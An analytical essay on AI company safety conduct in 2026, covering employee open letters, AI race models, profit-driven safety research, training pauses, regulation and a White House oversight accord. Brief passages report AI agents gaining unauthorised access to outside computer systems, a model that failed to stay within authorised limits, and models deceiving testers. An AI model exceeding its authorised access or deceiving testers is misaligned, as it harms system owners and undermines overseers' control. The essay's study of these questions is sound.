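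*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is more useful because its signatories work for AI companies. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) copied it that day under the same title. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The shares of staff in the table are estimates reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, based on slightly later counts of signatures and the number of employees on LinkedIn.

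| Company | 2023 statement | 2026 signatories at launch | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | Altman signed | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | Hassabis signed | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | LeCun did not sign | 62 | No estimate |
| xAI | Not yet announced | None reported | No estimate |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. The true share of Google employees who signed is probably even lower, because it was calculated from a group of only about 10,000 employees, while the signatories include people outside that group, such as those in Google Cloud.

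These differences may reflect the risk of signing as well as belief. Amodei signed the letter, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their boss. Meta's employees had no such reassurance. Mark Zuckerberg argued on the same day that giving everyone access to powerful AI would guard against a few companies and governments controlling it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Sixty-two Meta employees signed anyway, including Zhao, who commented that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Leaders and staff at one company can therefore disagree, and classifying the company under a single code would hide that disagreement.

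xAI's absence is more surprising, given Musk's warnings, and thezvi calls it conspicuous. It could mean that few people there share Musk's old fears, that they expected trouble for signing, or that nobody in the organisers' circle knew them. The last possibility would be an effect of the network rather than of belief. The small number of signatures from outside America says even less, because the letter was a request to Washington.

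The wording also limits what a signature can prove. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down the danger, since readers could take "emerging risks" to mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate, and defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. The letter asks for the ability to slow down later and doesn't require any company to delay anything now, so most employees gave up little by signing it.

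Resigning is a greater sacrifice, but it can move concerned staff from one company to another without increasing their total number. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking employers not to forbid criticism about risk, The Hill reported. The letter followed OpenAI's decision to dissolve one of its best-known safety teams, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that team, had already resigned and joined Anthropic. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, former OpenAI employees who signed the letter, appear as Anthropic staff on the 2026 list. Anthropic's high rate of signing is therefore partly due to people who left OpenAI.

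### Why a worried founder might race

A founder who believes AGI is dangerous has a reason not to build it, but may decide to build it anyway if they believe somebody else will. Altman made this argument to Musk in a May 2015 email that later became public through their legal dispute. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

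A little algebra shows what the argument requires. Suppose that *r* is the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds AGI first, *s* is the chance if the founder does, and *q* is the founder's chance of winning the race. Suppose also that an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* to the risk whoever wins. If the founder stays out, the risk is *r*. If the founder enters, it becomes:

*q*(*s* + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(*r* + *d*) = *r* − *q*(*r* − *s*) + *d*

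Entering therefore reduces the risk only if *q*(*r* − *s*) is greater than *d*. A founder who puts the rival's risk at 20%, their own at 10% and their chance of winning at 25% would reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points, before counting the effect of the extra competition. If the competition adds more than 2.5 points, entering makes catastrophe more likely.

The argument is valid, but founders are badly placed to judge the numbers. Each can easily believe they are more careful than the others, though only one can be the most careful. They can also easily overlook the harm from extra competition, because most of it happens inside other companies. In March 2023, Musk incorporated xAI and signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

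On this reasoning, a worried founder should spend heavily on safety research, which lowers *s*, but resist any delay that lowers *q*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit this pattern fairly well, since they lead on safety research but have weakened their pledges to pause. So founders' beliefs may predict what a company does about safety, but not what it will give up for it.

Many employees face a version of the same choice. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, says that some AI researchers think their technology might kill everyone but are building it anyway. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. An employee who thinks this way might support a coordinated slowdown and still work hard on the next model.

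### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics offer a simpler account, in which companies warn about catastrophe because it is good for business. The warnings, they argue, make a company's product seem powerful and the company seem more trustworthy than its rivals. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", in which company leaders describe a terrible danger, present themselves as the responsible people to handle it, and conclude that they must build the technology quickly before somebody worse does. Ahmed makes a related charge about lobbying. She told Hendrix that technology companies play on American fears of losing economic dominance so that the government will listen to their ideas about regulation.

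The timing of the warnings counts against the strong form of this charge. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that machines operating at a higher level would bring the catastrophe of their dominance "nearer and nearer". Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the problem by the early 2000s, and Legg wrote his thesis before he had a company to promote. Altman's blog post is weaker evidence, because within three months of writing it he was discussing a new AI project with Musk. An old and sincere idea can still be used as advertising, so the dates show only that companies did not invent the fear.

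Some employees have also risked large sums to speak freely, which suggests that their warnings are not marketing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned in September 2026 before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. These cases are convincing evidence that the people who left were sincere, but they don't show that the executives who stayed are equally sincere. Kokotajlo and Coxon both seem to have concluded that their employers were not careful enough.

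A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than for discussing its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. These accounts give further reason to doubt the marketing theory, since the reviewers would have had less reason to object if frightening the public reliably helped sales.

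Companies may advertise some dangers and hide others. If marketing is their main motive, they should publish far more warnings that future models may be immensely powerful, which make the companies look impressive, than reports that a current model deceived a tester or broke into another firm's computers. Frequent, prompt and detailed reports of such embarrassing failures would suggest that companies mean what they say, at least where no law or leak had forced the disclosure.

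### Separating belief from network

In most of the cases so far, researchers cannot separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of networks, because the people involved had both the concern about AI and the connections to others who shared it. Amodei, for example, worried about AI and also knew many others who did. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to find people who had only the concern or only the connections.

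Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is close to a case of belief without the network. He signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence from Beijing, far from the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, and his company's safety programme still earned a poor grade. This suggests that conviction does little without colleagues who can turn it into tests and rules. It could also mean that the graders don't recognise safety work done in an unfamiliar style, or that Zhang's conviction was not strong. The professors who took FTX money without asking about its purpose are the opposite case. FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 created a natural experiment, because the Future Fund dissolved for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. If its grantees had acted from belief, most should have continued their safety research with less money or found another funder. If the money and contacts had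 mattered more, many should have returned to other subjects. Nobody appears to have checked, though the list of grants and the grantees' later papers are mostly public.

For companies, researchers would learn more from changes in staff and leadership than from comparisons at one date. If networks matter, then when a group of safety researchers moves from one company to another, both companies should gradually change how they test their models, even if neither changes its leader. When a company replaces a sceptical leader with a worried one but keeps the same staff, any change in its willingness to delay a release is better evidence that the leader's beliefs matter. Researchers would have to establish those beliefs from emails, theses or interviews that came before the company had anything to sell, and use earlier jobs, joint papers and grants to measure ties separately. They should also judge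 conduct by postponed launches and refused contracts, because a company full of well-connected people can easily produce a good safety page.

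## Do competition, profit and regulation explain more than type?

Whether a company postpones a launch depends partly on what its rivals would do in the meantime, what its customers will pay for and what the law requires. These pressures can change within months while the company's legal form, stated goal and founders stay the same, so they might explain changes in conduct that a classification by type cannot. It is less clear that they explain why two companies under the same pressure behave differently.

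### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of how competition could affect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

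A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *D* to the second team, because that is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. Overtaking pays if

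*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is at most *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. If it takes any more care, the second team will skimp on safety and win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles that safety level to 0.6. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it overtakes (0.6 − 0.3) or stays behind (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by reducing safety to get ahead. With enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

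Shared goals lower *e* in this model because if two teams want the same thing from AI, neither loses much when the other builds it first. Unlike the usual argument about humanitarian goals, this one depends on whether rivals' goals are compatible and whether the teams trust one another to carry them out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that AI should benefit humanity, but Sam Altman argued for starting OpenAI partly so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI. Companies with identical mission statements can also care about losing sales to each other.

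The table gives the overall chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The figures are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
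| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and extra teams increase it. The teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Transparency could therefore increase the risk, because a company that publishes its models' test scores shows its rivals how close they are.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites both this model and the 2020 survey's 72 projects in discussing the dangers of racing. But the 72 projects are not equivalent to 72 teams in the model, because only a team with some chance of winning puts pressure on the leader.

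The race hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the public-information case, and its formula gives each of two teams with enmity of 1 an expected payoff of about 0.17. If both could commit to complete safety, each would expect 0.5. Selfish teams would therefore gain from a binding agreement, but each would be tempted to break a voluntary one.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. It assumes one race with one final winner, but AI companies release new systems every few months and keep competing after a rival overtakes them. It also assumes that safety always slows development. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that AI may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world, so developers would have reason to provide them anyway. The discussion also raised the idea of adding a government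 regulator to the model.

Another doubtful assumption is that a careless team suffers only if it wins. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster and save money but risk a setback to themselves, which becomes more likely the more often they skip precautions. A company suffers this kind of setback if its AI breaks into someone else's computers, so even a selfish company has some reason to be careful.

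People may also respond to a race differently from the perfectly calculating teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The finding about losing was exploratory, and a participant in a game risks far less than a company does. That finding is consistent with the leading developers' higher grades in the AI Safety Index, but those companies also have more money to spend on safety.

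### Safety that pays

Competing to build AGI would strain most companies' finances if the research earned nothing along the way. Baum's 2017 survey used the term "profit-R&D synergy" for cases where long-term AGI research also makes money in the short term. A company with this synergy doesn't need the patient donors that OpenAI needed in its early years, because each advance toward AGI also improves its products.

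Restraint is more expensive when AGI research also produces next quarter's product, because a pause immediately reduces sales and may send customers to a rival. If the research earned nothing for decades, pausing it for six months would save money. Listed and private companies both face the cost of pausing commercially useful research, even if their founders have good intentions.

But customers also want AI that works reliably, so some safety research is profitable too. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) studied which kinds in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by research area. For each area, they considered whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.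 The last column of the table summarizes their analysis.

| Research area | Papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Appeal to technical recruits and ideas for better models |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 | Sales for higher-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
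| Preventing AI from seeking power | 3 | Little now, and it may limit what products can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products |
| New, inherently safer kinds of AI | 2 | Little while existing methods work |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law and fewer damaging leaks |
| Building small models that misbehave, to study them | 1 | Little, and it may cause alarm or legal trouble |
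| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 | Better products, but nobody is clearly to blame for failures |
| Controlling AI that may be hostile | 0 | Little, except permission to use riskier models |

The four most popular areas account for 69 of the 80 papers (86%), and each offers a company something it can use. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much better at doing what users ask. By contrast, a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may frighten the public and encourage regulators to act. If a similar model later causes harm, a court could find that the company knew about the danger.

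Incentives don't fully explain which papers companies publish. Customers would highly value honest AI, yet only three papers address it, perhaps because companies keep commercially useful results to themselves. Delaney and colleagues also note that Anthropic pioneered the study of deliberately misbehaving models, against its apparent interests. It also wrote most of the interpretability papers, which they suggest may reflect its own values and history. They left company values out of their analysis, so it can't show how much values explain beyond incentives. The count is also more than two years old and covers only papers that a company posted on its website or whose first author worked there.

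Recent economic work suggests the same division between profitable and unprofitable safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on someone else's AI model bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these firms generally leads the model's developer to invest more in safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise argues that fierce competition should produce considerable protection against many kinds of accidents, but that companies neglect research into catastrophes, which are rare or have never happened. Customers who can compare how often two chatbots make mistakes still cannot compare how likely each developer is to lose control of a future system.

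Profit therefore helps to explain why companies with different legal forms publish similar safety research, and why they get lower grades on extreme risks. An outsider who counts safety papers without checking which ones also improve the product will overestimate how much a company cares about preventing catastrophe.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test than any comparison at one date, because companies changed their conduct several times while their type mostly stayed the same. In February, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

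Between April and September, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. That month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

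OpenAI paused training again in September and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that OpenAI tightened its security and cut its most advanced training off from the internet. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

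The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses are stronger evidence than a new mission statement would be. But a company that cannot keep its AI inside a test environment has to stop and repair the environment even if it is not worried about human extinction, because another break-in could bring lawsuits, angry customers and a government investigation. The pauses at OpenAI are therefore good evidence that incidents can change a company's conduct, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had become more worried about catastrophe.

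Anthropic's next step is harder to explain as a repair. On 30 November it announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident or concern had led to the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and to better protect its weights from theft. It will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

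Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay set Anthropic back, because they don't know whether it would otherwise have been ready to begin training in November.

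Institution type does not help explain this sequence. Anthropic was a privately held public benefit corporation both when it weakened its pledge in February and when it paused training in the summer. It listed its shares on 19 November and announced its longest delay 11 days later. People who feared shareholder pressure would have predicted the opposite. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

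Competition explains the February change better, and the incidents explain the summer pauses. By November several pressures favored a delay, so it is difficult to attribute the delay to any one of them. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, the public was paying more attention to AI accidents, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. Many of Anthropic's employees had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

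### When only one company slows down

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both argue that companies cannot solve the problem one at a time. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Society could raise these limits as safety methods improve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI described its own pause as costly. The company had paused without knowing whether other laboratories were meeting comparable standards.

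*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint might achieve. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. They race through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The company that finishes first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, so all three go too fast.

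| Situation in the model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three companies race | 75% |
| One company slows to the jointly best pace, and the others respond | 57% |
| All three race but spend 25% of computing on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| A common rule sets the jointly best pace for all three | 6% |

When one company slows down, its rivals also slow down a little, cutting the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. Even so, one company slowing down alone achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Spending more on safety also helps less than one might expect, because the companies feel safer and race faster.

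Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and they depend heavily on his assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He also set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would devote half their computing to capability research. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies compete this hard. Coordination still helps under a much more optimistic starting assumption. If the initial risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

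One of Gan's results bears on the old dispute between Goertzel and Bostrom about openness. If every company published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to imply the opposite, because a team with no lead would take no safety precautions. The results differ because a team in their model can still win by cutting its precautions, whereas any advance in Gan's model reaches rivals at once. Real open-source releases come late and leave things out, so they are more likely to narrow a lead than to end the competition.

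*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why speed matters even if every company keeps its safety team. The sooner AI reaches each new level of capability, the less time researchers have to learn from systems at the previous level. Racing also makes a company less willing to stop when its tests show that it has gone beyond what it can develop safely.

The race model also helps to explain why Amodei opposes stopping AI development, which he called neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the model's terms, he has low enmity towards other American companies but very high enmity towards a Chinese state project. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which limits how much caution he can recommend.

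### Laws that ignore institution type

Legislators can impose a common rule on developers, and recent laws on advanced AI apply according to a developer's size or its models' capability. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developers must test and secure these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

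California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to developers based on their size or capability.

These thresholds apply whether a developer is listed, private or under nonprofit control. Institution type still matters indirectly, because only companies are likely to have $500 million in revenue and few universities could pay for so much computing. The EU's Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research or military use, so an academic or defence project could avoid duties that a company with the same model would have.

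If regulation causes safety engagement, companies should do more once a law applies to them. The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks by mid-2024, and Meta followed in February 2025. They all did so before SB 53 became law, so it cannot be why they first published, though they may have been anticipating laws like it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company can gain by developing its own safety tests before regulators decide which tests to require.

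SB 53 now makes it hard for the largest developers to withdraw their frameworks, but it doesn't require the frameworks to be strict. A developer can weaken its framework, though it must publish the new version and its reasons if the change is substantial. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Publishing a framework is now a poor sign of a company's motives, because the law requires the largest developers to do it whether or not they care about safety.

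Audits and fines could have more effect on substance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that both raise spending on safety without extra government spending, though they reduce the profits from adopting AI and might slow its spread. Subsidies would raise both safety spending and profits, but the public would pay for them.

Amodei now wants legislation that goes further than any of these laws. He proposes mandatory outside testing and a power for the authorities to block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days, which suggests how long it thinks it can wait while its competitors don't have to.

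A leading company might also make such proposals because it would benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain an anti-competitive "moat". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports his warning alongside the agency's investigation of several AI companies. Anthropic's delay counts somewhat against this explanation, because a company interested only in burdening its rivals could have asked for the law without slowing itself down first.

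### Six signatures on one page

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They differ in ownership, control and stated mission. The accord fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and commits each company to the same four layers of oversight:

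- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they stay within their limits
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan argues that it would therefore leave the race as fast as before, even if the audits made each company somewhat safer.

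Some of the companies already have most of what the accord describes. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can stop a release, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Meta is a better test of the accord's effect, because its safety framework gives its board no power over whether to release a model. The accord will have changed how Meta works if the company creates an independent committee that can make managers fix a problem before launch. A committee that only receives reports would make Meta's formal structure more like OpenAI's but leave its managers as free as they are now.

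The outside audits have a similar weakness. In *Schellman CEO* (Fortune, 2026), Desai sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but the concern is reasonable. Delaney and colleagues had already warned that outside testers may go easy on companies if those companies prefer to hire whoever sets the easiest tests.

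The companies met administration officials on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each will form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same day. The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but a company could meet all of them without delaying a model.

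So far, pressure has made the companies most alike in the steps that require the least of them. All six signed the accord, but they have responded very differently to calls for a slower pace. Anthropic delayed its next model and asked for a law. OpenAI stopped training after its own incidents and proposed shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories. Meta reported one delay but saw no need for a general slowdown. Despite their shared commitments, the companies still differ in their leaders' beliefs and the size of their leads, and both could explain these different responses.

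Enforcement could make the companies' actual safety practices more alike, but it could also lead them to promise less. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that breaks a detailed public safety promise is easier to accuse of deception than one that made only vague promises. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so by February all six could have the same four layers of oversight without outsiders knowing whether any auditor had found a serious problem or whether a board had delayed a launch because of one.
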